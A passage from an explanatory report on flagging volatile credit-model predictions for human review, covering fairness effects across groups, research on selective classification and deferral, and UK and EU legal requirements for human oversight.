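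The best form of help may also differ between cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an earlier system by Buçinca and colleagues that chose among no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and advice on request. The system used the correctness of the recommendation as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, but a bank can't know whether a recommendation is correct when it makes the decision. Volatility could replace correctness as the stand-in if tests show that it predicts errors.

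### Who gets flagged

Models can have more volatile scores for groups with little training data, because a few unusual borrowers can shift the scores of similar applicants. Members of those groups are then flagged more often, so they wait longer and answer more questions. Whether they also get better decisions depends on whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce within each group. The next table divides the 1,000 flagged cases from the start of this section by the length of the applicant's credit history.

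| | Short credit history | Long credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged | 500 (25%) | 500 (6%) |
| Wrong decisions among those flagged | 20 | 180 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 16 | 144 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 24 | 16 |
| Change in errors | +8 | −128 |

The total still falls by 120, so the bank would consider the policy a success. But applicants with short histories are four times as likely to be flagged, and they get more wrong decisions with review than without it. This could happen if their scores vary between 0.02 and 0.10, well below the cutoff of 0.20. Flagging by flip rate would avoid much of the problem.

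A group can also receive too few flags. If the bank guards against overfitting by requiring at least 200 borrowers on each side of every split, a decision tree can't give a group of 150 borrowers its own branch, so it scores them together with other borrowers. Their scores may be steady, and so go unflagged, but still be wrong. Equal flagging rates therefore don't prove equal treatment, and the bank has to compare the errors that remain in each group after review.

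Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, provide the main evidence on how flagging rules affect different groups, although they studied low confidence rather than volatility. They trained models on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. Such a model does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed.

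As the models declined more cases, their average accuracy on the rest improved on all five datasets. The results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs, and on three others, including the X-rays, it rose or fell depending on how many cases the model declined. On the fifth, which concerned logical relations between sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

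Declining cases can lower a group's accuracy. Each prediction's score is the model's confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model declines every case between −1 and 1, the effect on accuracy depends on the group's average score.

| Group's average | Accuracy before declining cases | Accuracy on the remaining cases |
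|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

In the second group, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so removing the unsure ones leaves a less accurate set. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, declining more cases raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Most lenders' models are right more than half the time for every large group, so a widening accuracy gap between groups is a more likely problem for them than a fall in one group's accuracy.

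These accuracy figures cover only the cases the model still decides. A group whose hardest cases go to excellent reviewers could do better overall even if the model's accuracy on its remaining cases falls. To judge the whole system, the bank has to count the reviewers' errors too, as the table on credit histories does.

The researchers tried to reduce the accuracy gap between groups before flagging any cases. They trained models to minimise the loss for whichever group had the highest loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. These models had much more similar accuracy across groups, and declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on every dataset, though small gaps remained on two. The method requires group labels in the training data, which a lender may not have.

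Pesenti and colleagues later found that three methods for deferring cases to humans deferred rare classes far more often than common ones. On a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of training images showed a collapsed lung, methods that deferred 10% of all images deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital may want this if its radiologists are good at spotting the condition. Sargeant and colleagues list other remedies, including correcting the model's probabilities and setting separate flagging thresholds for different groups. If faulty probabilities are causing the extra flags, correcting them is the better place to start because it removes the cause.

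### What the law asks of human review

In the UK, Sargeant and colleagues argue that a rule for withholding uncertain predictions could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The same rule applies to everyone, but it can put a protected group at a disadvantage by sending its members into a slower and less consistent process. A lender would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrong decisions. Volatility flags raise the same issue. A bank with figures like those for short credit histories would find it hard to defend the policy if applicants with short histories came mostly from a protected group.

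Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

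In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. Adding a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22.

Flagging volatile cases does not by itself satisfy these duties. A bank that flags 1,000 of its 10,000 applications still decides 9,000 automatically. Ana's score is steady, but if the bank refused her for some other reason, she would have the same right to human intervention as Ben. Even for the flagged cases, review may not be enough if reviewers almost always accept the model's decision without examining the file.

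Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their decisions. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

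A volatility flag can help meet part of Article 14 by showing an overseer where the model's output is fragile. It doesn't warn about predictions that are wrong but stable, or give reviewers the training, time or authority they need to overrule the model.
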